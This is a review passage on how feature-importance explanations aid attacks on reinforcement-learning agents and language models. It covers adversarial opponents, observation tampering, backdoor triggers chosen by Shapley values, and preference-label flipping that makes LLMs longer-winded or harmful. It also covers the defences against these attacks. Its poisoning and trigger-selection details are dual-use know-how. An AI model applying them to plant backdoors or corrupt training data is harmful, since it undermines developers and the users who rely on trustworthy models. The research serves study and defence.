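Gleave and colleagues attacked published agents that had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent trains against earlier versions of its rival. They froze each victim and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The adversary earned a reward only for winning. It could play the victim as often as it needed but had no access to the victim's weights.

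In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversarial blocker won 86% of games, while a normal blocker won 47%.

Blockers that went limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time in this game, so the trained adversary must have won by getting into particular positions that disrupted the runner. To check this, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker by always showing the runner the same typical position for it. The runner then won 99% of its games against the adversary. This defence doesn't require explaining the runner's behaviour, unlike Guo and colleagues' defence, which hid the blocker only at the steps EDGE marked as critical. But hiding the blocker all the time made the runner worse against a normal blocker, which beat it 78% of the time.

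The attack's success also depends on how much of the victim's input the opponent controls. In a sumo game between humanoid robots, where a player that falls over loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than normal opponents. It also did much worse when the players had simpler four-legged bodies, whose joint positions add 15 numbers to the victim's observation, compared with 24 for the humanoids.

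### Adding an explanation of the victim

In Gleave and colleagues' attack, the adversary learns only from whether it won. *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) adds a second goal, making the victim change its action, and uses feature importance to decide when that goal should count most.

The attacker doesn't have the victim's weights but can record what the victim observes and does at each step. It uses these records to train two networks. The first, F, imitates the victim's policy by predicting its action from its observation. The second predicts the victim's next observation from its current one and both players' actions. Together they let the attacker estimate how the victim would react if the adversary moved differently.

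The adversary then trains to maximise

L_PPO + λₜ L_dev, where L_dev = ‖âᵥ − aᵥ‖ − ‖ôᵥ − oᵥ‖.

L_PPO is the usual PPO objective, which rewards winning. In the second term, aᵥ and oᵥ are the victim's next action and observation in the recorded game, and âᵥ and ôᵥ are the action and observation predicted if the adversary changes its move. The double bars give the size of a difference. If the blocker shifts an arm, changing the runner's observation by 0.1 and its action by 0.8, the term is 0.7. If the blocker leaps sideways and changes both by 0.8, the term is zero. The adversary therefore looks for moves that change the victim's observation only slightly but change its action a lot.

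The explanation sets the weight λₜ. At each step the attacker uses the gradient of F to score each part of the observation. It keeps only the scores g̃ for the features that describe the adversary, using a mask M that is 1 for those features and 0 for the rest, and computes

I = ‖F(oᵥ) − F(oᵥ ⊙ g̃ ⊙ M)‖, λₜ = 1/(1 + I),

where ⊙ multiplies the lists item by item. The second F sees only the adversary's features, scaled by their importance, with everything else set to zero. If it still predicts almost the same action, those features must matter a great deal at that moment, so I is small and λₜ is large. With I = 0.2 the weight is 0.83, and with I = 4 it is 0.2. (Wu and colleagues then rescale the weights to run from 0 to 1.)

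The explanation therefore acts as a timing signal, much like EDGE's ranking of steps. It strengthens the blocker's incentive to disturb the runner when the runner's action depends most on the blocker, but it doesn't specify how the blocker should move.

### What the explanation added

Wu and colleagues tested the attack in You-Shall-Not-Pass and a simulated version of Pong, training each adversary from eight starting points. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, their adversaries won about 60% of games on average, compared with 50% for Gleave and colleagues' method. In Pong, they won 100%, compared with 90%. The You-Shall-Not-Pass blocker also trained faster, reaching a 50% win rate after about 11 million steps, while the older method took 20 million.

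The 50% achieved with an explanation is lower than the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for the same game without one. Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the choice of starting points. Gleave and colleagues also reported the best of five training runs, whereas the 50% is an average over all eight.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the new attack also has the deviation term and uses the victim's observations. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, however, Wu and colleagues also tested versions of the attack that differed only in how they set λₜ.

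| How the attack sets λₜ | Games the blocker wins |
|---|---|
| No deviation term (Gleave and colleagues' method) | about 50% |
| A constant | about 50% |
| From randomly generated feature importance | about 40% |
| From any of three gradient-based explanations | about 60% |

The explanation therefore adds about 10 points over a constant weight. It adds 20 points over a random explanation, but that comparison overstates the benefit because an attacker with no explanation would choose the constant weight. The deviation term added nothing with a constant weight, so the whole improvement over the older attack depended on changing the weight from step to step.

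Some doubt remains about the 10 points. The constants were 0.01, 0.05 and 0.08, low for a weight that can range from 0 to 1, and a larger constant might have done better, although the poor result with random importance suggests that a larger weight isn't enough by itself. Wu and colleagues also didn't try a simple rule such as raising the weight when the two robots are close, much like timing an attack on a Pong agent by the ball. Other design choices mattered at least as much as the explanation. Measuring the differences in L_dev by Euclidean distance, for example, lowered the win rate below that of the older method.

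The attack worked about equally well when Wu and colleagues replaced the imitation F with the victim's real network, so keeping the weights secret gave no protection here. Publishing a saliency map of the victim would probably have given the attacker little help, because the attacker could already compute one that worked as well.

### Misleading one member of a team

An attacker who can alter an agent's observations directly has far more control than an opponent, who can only change how the opponent itself appears to the agent. Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, altered the observations of one member of a five-unit team in StarCraft II. (Jieyu Lin led this work, and Yen-Chen Lin led the strategically-timed attack.) The team had trained together, but each unit acted on its own observation, a list of 96 numbers between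 −1 and 1.

The attacker first trains a policy to pick the action by the chosen unit that would hurt its team most. Training this policy requires only the ability to run the unit in the game. The attacker then uses the gradients of the unit's network to alter its observation so that the unit takes that action.

A saliency map chooses which numbers to alter. For each pair of features i and j, let α be the rate at which the target action's Q value rises when both increase, and β the same rate summed over all other actions. The pair's score is

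S(i, j) = −αβ if α and β have opposite signs, and 0 otherwise.

A high score means that changing the pair of features makes the target action look better and the others worse. The attacker changes the top pair by a small step, recomputes the map and repeats until the unit picks the target action. Lin and colleagues used pairs because a single feature tended to move all the Q values together. The unit's own health, for example, affects its prospects whichever action it takes.

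The full attack cut the team's win rate from 98.9% to zero, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4. The unit walked away from its team, hid until the battle was nearly lost and then went out to be killed. But choosing the unit's actions carefully added little to the damage, since the team won only 3.4% of its games when Lin and colleagues made the unit act at random. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise found that neither of two common training methods produced StarCraft II teams that could withstand a traitor.

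The saliency map's job was to get the unit to obey at the lowest cost in altered input. Lin and colleagues compared it with an attack that follows the same gradients but changes every feature instead of ranking them. With both attacks aiming for the action the unit rated lowest, the results were:

| Attack on the observation | Fall in team reward | Average total change to the 96 features |
|---|---|---|
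| Gradient, all features | 8.36 | 20.37 |
| Gradient, features ranked by saliency | 9.78 | 6.34 |

The ranked attack did somewhat more damage than the unranked one with less than a third of the total change to the observations. This is the closest the paper comes to showing that explanations help the attacker. The difference would barely show in win rates, since the team won only about 7% of its games even against the unranked attack. Part of the reduction in total change comes from Lin and colleagues' choice to add up the changes, which favours an attack that alters a few features by a lot. A defender who checks whether any single reading has jumped might find the unranked attack harder to spot. The ranking is also not the only difference between the attacks, because only the ranked attack takes account of the actions it wants the unit to avoid.

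Lin and colleagues assumed that the attacker had already got into one unit and could not choose which one. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested how much that choice matters by applying the same disturbance to teammates picked by a rule or at random. Picking by the rule lowered the teams' performance by a further 6% or so on average in StarCraft and in a warehouse game, and by a further 11.5% in a foraging game. These gains are modest, but they were measured against a random control, which most of the attacks on agents lack.

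### A gradient mask for a walking robot

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) applied feature importance to a simulated four-legged robot. The robot observes 34 numbers, such as its height, joint angles and speeds. The attacker has white-box access and can add a small error to each number.

A network M, trained to reduce the robot's long-term reward, marks each of the 34 features as critical (1) or redundant (0). The attack then changes the observation by

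ε · [βM + (1 − β)(1 − M)] · sign(gradient),

where ε is the largest change allowed, here 0.125, and the gradient gives the direction that disturbs the robot's action most. Critical features receive a share β of the allowed change and redundant ones receive 1 − β. The attack sets β by comparing the average gradient of the two groups, so that β rises when the critical features have the larger gradients.

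The method concentrates the attack on critical features less than its description suggests. The formula applies a sigmoid function to a ratio between 0 and 1, so β ranges only from 0.5 to about 0.73, although Zhang and colleagues write that it approaches 1 when the critical features dominate. Critical features therefore receive at most about 2.7 times the change that redundant ones do.

They compared the attack with eight gradient-based attacks and with random noise, running ten episodes of up to four seconds for each. On flat ground, the robot's reward was 0.975 without an attack and 0.967 with random noise, so random errors of this size had little effect. The masked attack lowered the reward to 0.623, and the next most effective attack lowered it to 0.777. The masked attack also gave the lowest reward on hills (0.698, against 0.769 for the next most effective attack) and among obstacles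 (0.486 against 0.588).

These leads are uncertain because each attack was run for only ten episodes. The flat-ground rewards varied so much that the difference of 0.154 has a standard error of about 0.12. The robot fell four times under the masked attack and also four times under each of two rival attacks.

The experiment also doesn't show what the mask contributed, because Zhang and colleagues' ablation varies only ε. They needed to run the same attack with a random mask, or with the same change to every feature. On flat ground, the masked attack left the robot with a reward of 0.623, compared with 0.833 for the closest unmasked rival, which also adds a little noise before it computes the gradient. The mask may account for much of this difference, but the training could also matter, because it optimised only the masked attack for long-term damage.

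### Does a gradient ranking count as an explanation?

All three attacks that use feature importance rely on gradients computed inside the attack. They never turn these gradients into a picture or text for a person to read. One could reasonably object that this is just optimisation, and that calling the gradients an explanation makes explanations look more dangerous than they are.

The research literature mostly counts such gradients as explanations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers use saliency maps to explain agents and found 46 claims, 21 of which relied on gradient maps. *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation* (Xing, Nagata and colleagues, 2023) also treats the gradient as one of the two main ways to make a saliency map. The other, blurring parts of the image, produces cleaner maps but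 is slow. In the paper's driving simulator, a new image arrived every 0.05 seconds. A gradient map took about 0.002 seconds to compute and a blur-based map took 0.97, so an attacker who must react in real time has a reason to prefer gradients. Wu and colleagues also chose gradient methods for their speed.

It seems more useful to call an attack explanation-based only if it ranks features or moments by importance and concentrates its effort on the highest-ranked ones. The attacks by Wu, Lin, Zhang and their colleagues do this, but an attack that pushes every feature in the direction of its gradient does not. If every use of a gradient counted, nearly every white-box attack on a neural network would be explanation-based and the term would lose its meaning.

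The label matters more for counting cases than for defence, because withholding explanations would not have stopped any of the three attacks. In each one, the attacker produced the ranking from the victim's network or an imitation of it.

### Saliency maps that fail when the game changes

A more serious objection is that these rankings may not reflect what determines the agent's actions. Atrey and colleagues tested this in two Atari games by changing the games themselves and checking whether the saliency maps changed as they should.

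In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a wall of bricks. Agents often drill a tunnel through the wall to get the ball behind it, and saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim there. If so, the highlight should move with the tunnel. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker in some positions and stronger in others. When they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle, the map still didn't match the original. The agent was evidently not responding to tunnels in general.

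In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, measurements showed essentially no relation between an enemy's saliency and its distance from the player, although enemies had seemed to become more salient as they approached. Moving the enemies changed almost nothing. Of the 46 published claims, 40 proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour and only three came with further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses about an agent but can't confirm them.

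A saliency map may still help an attacker if it is wrong about tunnels or enemies, so long as it picks out inputs that change the agent's behaviour. Another experiment by Atrey and colleagues supports this. In Amidar, the score displayed on the screen was often as salient as the player's own character, even though the display has no effect on the game. They altered the displayed score in four ways, for example by resetting it to zero every few steps. The agent collected less reward, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score hardly changed. The map therefore didn't show how much a given alteration would hurt the agent, but it correctly identified the score as an input the agent relied on, which gives an attacker enough to start experimenting.

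An attacker can also discard a bad feature-importance map more easily than an auditor can, because someone attacking a simulated agent finds out within a few games whether the map's ranking works. An auditor who wants to know why the agent acts as it does has no such quick test.

Wu and colleagues' results fit this reply. Their three gradient methods all gave win rates of about 60%, although earlier research had found that such methods differ in fidelity. On a small game with known important objects, Xing and colleagues scored versions of the same three methods at 0.84, 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. If the differences were similar in You-Shall-Not-Pass, they had little effect on the attack. Once an explanation is accurate enough, improving it further may not help the attacker, contrary to the survey claim that better explanations guide more damaging attacks. Some accuracy does matter,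 since the attack did worse with random importance values than with a constant.

The reply works best for attacks that act directly on the raw input, such as changing one number in an observation. It is weaker when a person reads the map, forms a theory about the agent and bases a strategy on that theory. Training an Amidar opponent to exploit the agent's supposed attention to nearby enemies would rely on a relationship that doesn't exist.

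### Retraining against the attack

The most common defence in these papers is to retrain the victim against its attacker. Wu and colleagues' retrained victims won more than 95% of their games against the adversaries they had trained on. But the retrained runner won only 16.3% against a regular blocker, and the retrained Pong agent won 41.4% against a regular opponent. Wu and colleagues suspected that the agents had forgotten normal play because they had practised only against the adversary, and suggested training them against both adversarial and regular opponents.

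Gleave and colleagues had already tried this. A runner that trained against both kinds of blocker lost only about 10% of its games to the adversary, and the normal blocker's win rate rose from 48% to 57%, a much smaller loss of skill for the runner. But when they trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the first one had. It used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found this somewhat encouraging, because it suggests that the runner had become harder to confuse and that the attacker had to interfere physically.

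Zhang and colleagues retrained their robot against the masked attack for 200 steps. On flat ground, it then lost less than 0.05 of its reward to attacks that had previously taken more than 0.2. They don't describe a test with a new mask trained against the improved robot, the kind of test that Gleave and colleagues' runner failed. Lin and colleagues didn't test a defence, but they suggested that teammates could watch each other for actions that don't fit the team's goal, and that training could treat every teammate as a possible traitor.

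Xing and colleagues tried to improve the explanation itself. They trained a copy of an agent to act like the original while shrinking the copy's gradient on every feature that a blur-based saliency map rated unimportant. The copy played about as well as the original and produced much cleaner maps. In an object-fetching game and the driving simulator, it was also far more robust to four attacks on its observations, while copying the agent without shrinking these gradients helped only slightly. So making an agent easier to explain can also make it harder to attack, at least when the agent stops depending on irrelevant inputs. But all four attacks use the agent's gradients, which the training had deliberately reduced. Xing and colleagues did not test the copy against an opponent like the falling blocker, which doesn't use the victim's gradients.

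## Choosing backdoor triggers and training data to poison

The attacks described so far target agents that have finished training. An attacker who can interfere with training can plant a backdoor, which makes the agent behave normally until it sees a particular pattern (the trigger) and then take an action the attacker chose. Explanations can help an attacker choose the trigger or the training examples to corrupt, and they can also help a defender detect the tampering.

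### How a backdoor enters an agent

Suppose an attacker supplies part of the simulator in which a Pong agent trains. In a small share of the training steps, the simulator displays a score of 99, which never occurs in a real game, and gives a large reward if the agent keeps its paddle still. The agent learns to play well, but also to freeze when the score is 99. Ordinary tests won't reveal this, because the score never reaches 99 in them.

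A badly chosen trigger can ruin the attack. If the trigger resembles a normal state, the agent may freeze in ordinary games and its owner will investigate. If the attacker starts poisoning the training too early, the agent may never learn to play. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *TooBadRL* that most earlier attacks set arbitrary features to fixed values. Their attack treats the agent's state as a list of numbers and chooses when to start, which number to alter and what value to give it.

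The attack first lets the agent train undisturbed and regularly measures its reward. It starts interfering once the latest few measurements are no longer significantly higher than the few before them, according to a standard statistical test. With five measurements in each group and the usual 5% threshold, it does so if even one measurement is no higher than its earlier counterpart.

It then picks the feature with the highest Shapley value. To choose the trigger's value, it starts from the middle of the feature's allowed range and repeatedly moves in the direction that makes the agent more likely to take the target action. To plant the backdoor, it writes the trigger into the agent's observation at intervals, sometimes replaces the agent's action with the target action, and gives the agent a large reward whenever it takes that action.

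Li and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter observations during training but doesn't know the network's structure or final weights. Ranking the features fits this assumption because it needs only the policy's outputs, but the search for the value doesn't, because it computes gradients through the policy network.

### Estimating Shapley values with a linear model

A hypothetical Pong agent receives three numbers: the height of the ball, the height of its own paddle and the displayed score. In one state, it chooses "up" with probability 0.9. To explain this, the method replaces some of the numbers with their averages and records how the policy's output changes.

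| Inputs that keep their real values (invented numbers) | Probability of "up" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Ball | 0.6 |
| Paddle | 0.4 |
| Score | 0.3 |
| Ball and paddle | 0.9 |
| Ball and score | 0.6 |
| Paddle and score | 0.4 |
| All three | 0.9 |

It then fits a linear model to these results,

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + φ₃z₃,

where each z is 1 if that input keeps its real value and 0 if the average replaces it. The fit gives each combination the weight

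(D − 1) / [C(D, k) · k · (D − k)],

where D is the number of inputs, k is how many keep their real values and C(D, k) is the number of combinations of that size. With three inputs, every partial combination has a weight of 1/3, and the best fit gives the ball 0.4, the paddle 0.2 and the score 0. These match the exact Shapley values. The ball adds 0.3 if it comes before the paddle and 0.5 if it comes after, which averages 0.4.

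In BipedalWalker, one of the test tasks, a two-legged robot observes 24 numbers. These can combine in almost 17 million ways, so the attack samples between 100 and 10,000 combinations for each state. It then averages the absolute values across many states. If the ball's value is 0.4 in one state and −0.5 in another, its overall importance is 0.45.

This ranking measures how strongly each input affects the agent's normal behaviour, which may not be the right way to choose a trigger. In the example, following it would put the trigger in the ball's height, which the agent needs to play. The agent ignores the displayed score, so a trigger there might do less harm to its normal play.

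### How well the attack works

Li and colleagues tested the attack on nine tasks, ranging from balancing a pole on a cart to making simulated robots run. They trained agents with three standard algorithms, PPO, TRPO and A2C, and compared the attack with five older methods: TrojDRL, BadRL, PAIT, UNIDOOR and TW-DRL, which is actually a method for watermarking agents.

Normal performance is the agent's reward without the trigger, scaled so that 0 is the worst observed result and 1 the best. Attack success is the share of triggered states in which the agent takes the target action. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low. The table gives averages over the three algorithms.

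| Task | Normal performance | Attack success | Combined score | Best rival's combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.899 | 0.870 (UNIDOOR) |
| Acrobot | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.841 | 0.821 (BadRL) |
| MountainCar | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.688 | 0.658 (PAIT) |
| BipedalWalker | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.740 | 0.702 (UNIDOOR) |
| LunarLander | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.743 | 0.740 (UNIDOOR) |
| Pendulum | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.805 | 0.803 (TW-DRL) |
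| Hopper | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.822 | 0.616 (BadRL) |
| Reacher | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.787 | 0.758 (TrojDRL) |
| Half-Cheetah | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.724 | 0.719 (UNIDOOR) |

The attack had the highest combined score in every task, but it was far ahead only in Hopper. Its lead over the best rival was under 0.04 in the other eight tasks and under 0.005 in three of those. The training algorithm mattered more, with attack success between 0.87 and 1.00 for agents trained with PPO and between 0.54 and 0.74 for those trained with A2C.

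The results include no score for agents trained without an attack, so they don't show how much the backdoor reduced normal performance. Some of the published numbers are also wrong. The paper reports an average attack success of 0.83 for Half-Cheetah, but the three results behind it average 0.73. In Pendulum, BadRL's combined score with PPO is 0.854, which is impossible because a harmonic mean can't be higher than both of the numbers it combines (0.809 and 0.820). Given these errors, a lead of a few thousandths is very weak evidence that one attack is better than another.

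### Does the attacker need the Shapley values?

Li and colleagues tested parts of the attack separately on four tasks, using agents trained with PPO. These are the combined scores:

| Trigger | Acrobot | BipedalWalker | Pendulum | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top Shapley feature, value found by gradient | 0.999 | 0.980 | 0.971 | 0.983 |
| All features at once | 0.996 | 0.962 | 0.961 | 0.970 |
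| Top Shapley feature, best simple value (median or midpoint) | 0.893 | 0.738 | 0.904 | 0.733 |
| Top Shapley feature, random value | 0.294 | 0.199 | 0.258 | 0.162 |

An attacker who skipped the ranking and altered every feature would lose at most 0.018 in the combined score. Some unexplained differences within the paper are larger than that, such as the full attack on Acrobot scoring 0.946 in the main results and 0.999 here. The paper's introduction mistakenly presents the 0.999 as an attack success rate, when it is the combined score. Altering every feature made the agent take the target action slightly more often in three of the four tasks, but scored lower overall because it harmed normal performance more, by up to five points.

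The ranking matters more if the attacker can alter only one feature, perhaps because they control one sensor or want to avoid notice. Features with higher Shapley values generally made better triggers, and some poor choices in BipedalWalker and Hopper scored below 0.2. But this comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the ranking, because the search for a trigger value relies on the agent already responding to the feature. If the agent ignores a feature, the search has no gradient and may leave the value at its midpoint, where the trigger looks like a normal state. An unusual value might have worked much better. An attacker could also try each feature in turn, which is easy in Pendulum because its state has only three numbers.

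Choosing the value well had a larger and clearer effect, improving on the best simple rule by between 0.07 and 0.25. That step uses gradients to optimise the trigger and doesn't produce an explanation. The timing test mattered less, since waiting for a fixed 40% to 50% of the training usually worked almost as well.

### Flipping the preferences that train a language model

Developers often train language models on human preferences. People see two answers to the same prompt and label the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. In both cases, an attacker who flips some of the labels changes what the language model learns. A dishonest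 annotator or training service could do this. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that finds the pairs on a chosen topic and reverses their labels.

*RLHFPoison* by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) poisons training examples to try to make a language model's answers longer while keeping them harmless. Longer answers cost users more because companies usually charge by the token. The paper doesn't use gradients to choose the examples. The survey by Cheng and colleagues, however, describes it as an explanation-based attack that used gradients to find influential training examples, poisoned a small percentage of them and made the model give harmful answers.

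Wang and colleagues began with the pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer. They scored both answers with a reward model trained on clean data and kept the pairs with the closest scores, up to a quarter of the dataset. From these they took the pairs that differed most in length, equal to 5% of the dataset, and flipped their labels. Keeping the pairs with the closest scores is nearly the opposite of what the survey describes, because it avoids the pairs that matter most to the model's safety training.

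They tested this on LLaMA-7B with a public set of about 330,000 safety preferences. The poisoned model gave a longer answer than the clean model to 73.10% of test prompts, compared with 57.09% when they flipped a random 5%. The random flips also came only from pairs with a longer rejected answer, so the comparison is fair. The share of harmful answers was 7.41% for the clean model, 9.90% with chosen flips and 13.65% with random ones. Without the second step, the attack lengthened 82.41% of answers, but 16.67% were harmful, which would make the attack easier to notice.

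Choosing the pairs therefore added 16 points, but very little of this came from explaining the model, since anyone with the data can see how long the answers are. When Wang and colleagues replaced the clean reward model with a public harm classifier, the attack worked at least as well: 75.72% of answers became longer and 8.31% were harmful.

### Choosing the pairs that change the model most

The survey's description is much closer to Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, who did try to elicit harmful answers by poisoning influential pairs. They first trained a model with DPO on clean data and computed a margin for each pair,

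m = β log[π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x)],

where x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred answer, y₂ the rejected one, π the trained model, π₀ the model before this training, and β a setting that limits how far training can move the model. A large margin means that training has taught the model to favour y₁ strongly. They flipped the pairs with the largest margins and added a trigger to the end of those prompts.

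Such pairs have a large effect because DPO weights each pair by how wrong the model is about it. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05. After the flip, the same model is badly wrong about the pair, so the weight rises to about 0.95.

GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the poisoned models' answers from 1 to 5. These are the ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Random pairs | Pairs with the largest margins |
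|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a chosen 0.5% of the data, about 212 pairs, did as much damage as poisoning a random 4%. The advantage looks smaller on the other measure, a clean reward model, where the chosen 0.5% scored 2.46, a random 4% scored 3.02 and a random 5% scored 4.26. The advantage also took time to appear. After two passes, GPT-4 rated the chosen 0.5% at 2.09 and a random 0.5% at 1.99.

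Pathmanathan and colleagues also tried a more elaborate ranking, which measured how closely each pair's gradient pointed in the average direction. This gradient-based method, which the survey emphasises, beat random choice but did worse than ranking by margin. When they used it to narrow down the high-margin pairs for Mistral 7B, the reward-based score fell from 1.62 to 0.55 with 0.5% of the data poisoned.

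The margin depends heavily on the model. Llama 2's most influential pairs had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's, while Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who can't get the victim model's weights would therefore have trouble finding the right pairs with a substitute model.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out the theory for a simpler kind of model, in which each answer's log-probability depends linearly on fixed features of the text. There, flipping a pair changes the training gradient by a fixed vector,

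v = oβΔψ,

where o is +1 or −1 depending on the original label and Δψ is the difference between the two answers' features. The vector stays the same throughout training. An attacker with a particular target model in mind therefore needs the smallest set of flips whose vectors add up to the required push. Finding that set is computationally hard in general, but it must contain at least ‖g‖/(2β) flips, where g is the gradient of the clean training objective at the target model. If ‖g‖ is 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100.

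This theory also suggests why choosing pairs by margin works. In the simple model, a pair's margin is proportional to how far its feature difference points in the direction that clean training shifted the model. Flipping the pairs with the largest margins therefore opposes this shift most strongly. In real language models the shift changes during training, so the theory is only a guide. *DPOison-VL* (2026) uses a related gradient score to choose poisoned examples for models that handle both images and text.

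Changing a model's preferences doesn't always change what it writes. In one experiment, *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the DPO pairs used to train two models. After training, the models preferred the poisoned answer in 98.70% and 99.60% of the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts the attack succeeded only 30% and 7% of the time. This may be because DPO only has to make the poisoned answer more likely than the alternative, so both can remain unlikely.

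### Influence functions on large language models

In principle, influence functions should be better than the margin at finding the examples that produce a particular behaviour. The influence of training example z on a test example t is

I(t, z) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where L is the model's loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Roughly, the formula estimates whether learning from z also makes t more likely. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended such approximations to models with up to 52 billion parameters and reports that they were competitive with much slower methods.

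Later tests were less favourable. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Zhe Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples. They then used three influence methods to trace the models' harmful answers back to the training examples responsible. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the methods ranked a harmful example first at least 92.5% of the time for Llama 2. When only 8% of the examples were harmful, this fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack needed only 0.5%, so the poisoned examples would be even harder for a defender to find.

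A much simpler method, which picks the training example whose internal representation is most similar to the test example's, was right 97.7% of the time in the 8% case. The test favours this method because it counts any harmful training example as correct, whether or not it caused the output. Zhe Li and colleagues partly addressed this by retraining models on the examples each method selected. The examples chosen by similarity produced better models in two of three tasks.

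Influence functions track changes in a model's parameters, but Zhe Li and colleagues found that these changes poorly predict its behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmful examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0.24% to 90.95%, while fine-tuning it on harmless examples left the rate at 0.48%. The parameters moved the same distance, 0.13, in both cases.

These failures limit how useful influence functions are to an attacker, but the attacks on preference data needed only text length and the margin.

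### Using explanations to find a trigger

SHINE, a defence that Yuan and others published in 2024, starts from recordings of an agent in an environment where the trigger may appear. As Cheng and colleagues describe it, SHINE first uses an explanation to find the states in which a trigger is probably active. It then looks for the features that mattered to the agent's decisions in all those states, and treats them as the trigger. For the Pong agent that freezes at a score of 99, it should first find the moments when the agent froze, then identify the score display as the trigger. Finally, SHINE retrains the agent to ignore the trigger while preserving its performance in a clean environment, with a theoretical guarantee that the agent becomes more robust.

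*BehaviorGuard* (2026) found that SHINE defended agents better than BIRD, which also reconstructs the trigger and then retrains the agent, because SHINE's reconstructions were more accurate. SHINE worked well for single agents and cooperative teams when the trigger was a fixed pattern in the observation, but it struggled in competitive games, where the trigger was a complex sequence. The favourable results are fairly credible because they come from the developers of a rival defence. SHINE also needs time to gather evidence. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which aims to detect a backdoor at each step, let SHINE collect whole episodes before making predictions, by which time the agent may already have crashed.

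Li and colleagues didn't test *TooBadRL* against SHINE. They report that Neural Cleanse, a detection method developed for classifiers, found none of their triggers, and that a defence which filters the agent's observations lowered the combined score by less than 6%. But *BehaviorGuard* found that Neural Cleanse reconstructs triggers in agents poorly, so its failure here is weak evidence that the triggers are hard to detect. SHINE handles triggers that set one feature to a fixed value well. Using the feature with the highest Shapley value might even make the trigger easier to find, because an explanation would highlight that feature first.

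### Does access to training favour the attacker or the defender?

To plant a backdoor with *TooBadRL*, an attacker must already be able to change an agent's observations, actions and rewards during training. Someone with that much control can also compute the Shapley values privately.

The agent's owner can compute the same explanations but has a harder search. The attacker needs to find only one trigger that works, and chooses when it appears. The owner doesn't know what the trigger looks like, and SHINE can't locate it in recordings where it never occurs. Searches for poisoned text have the same problem. Zhe Li and colleagues' similarity method found training examples with the right trigger at least 95.7% of the time, but every search started from an output that the trigger had already produced. Explanations therefore probably help an owner more after a suspicious failure than before one.

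The developer has the advantage with preference data because it holds every pair and the trained model, while an annotator may see only a small batch. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their attack assumes access to the whole dataset, and Pathmanathan and colleagues' attack also needs the victim's weights after clean training. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* includes a way to certify that no attack with a given number of flips can reach a particular target. A developer could use this to check its data.

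A developer can also use the attacker's ranking directly. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes removing the pairs whose flips would change training most, or giving them less weight, without identifying which labels are false. This limits the damage from the most harmful flips but discards honest pairs that may be among the most informative. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when they removed the 5% of examples with the highest training loss. The share of lengthened answers fell from 73.10% to 65.31%, but the share of harmful answers rose from 9.90% to 11.96%.

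*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that an attacker has no preference labels to flip when group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) scores a model's answers by fixed rules. Rule-based scoring suits tasks whose answers a program can check, such as arithmetic. An attacker can still poison the training if untrusted computers generate the answers.

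## Explaining why language models refuse, and the risk in knowing it

Preference training, which the attacks above corrupt, is also one way developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests. These refusals can fail when someone uses a jailbreak, a prompt written to get the model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Researchers have looked inside models to find out how refusals arise and why some jailbreaks prevent them. A developer could use this knowledge to strengthen refusals, but someone who has the model's weights could use it to weaken them.

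### Concepts as directions
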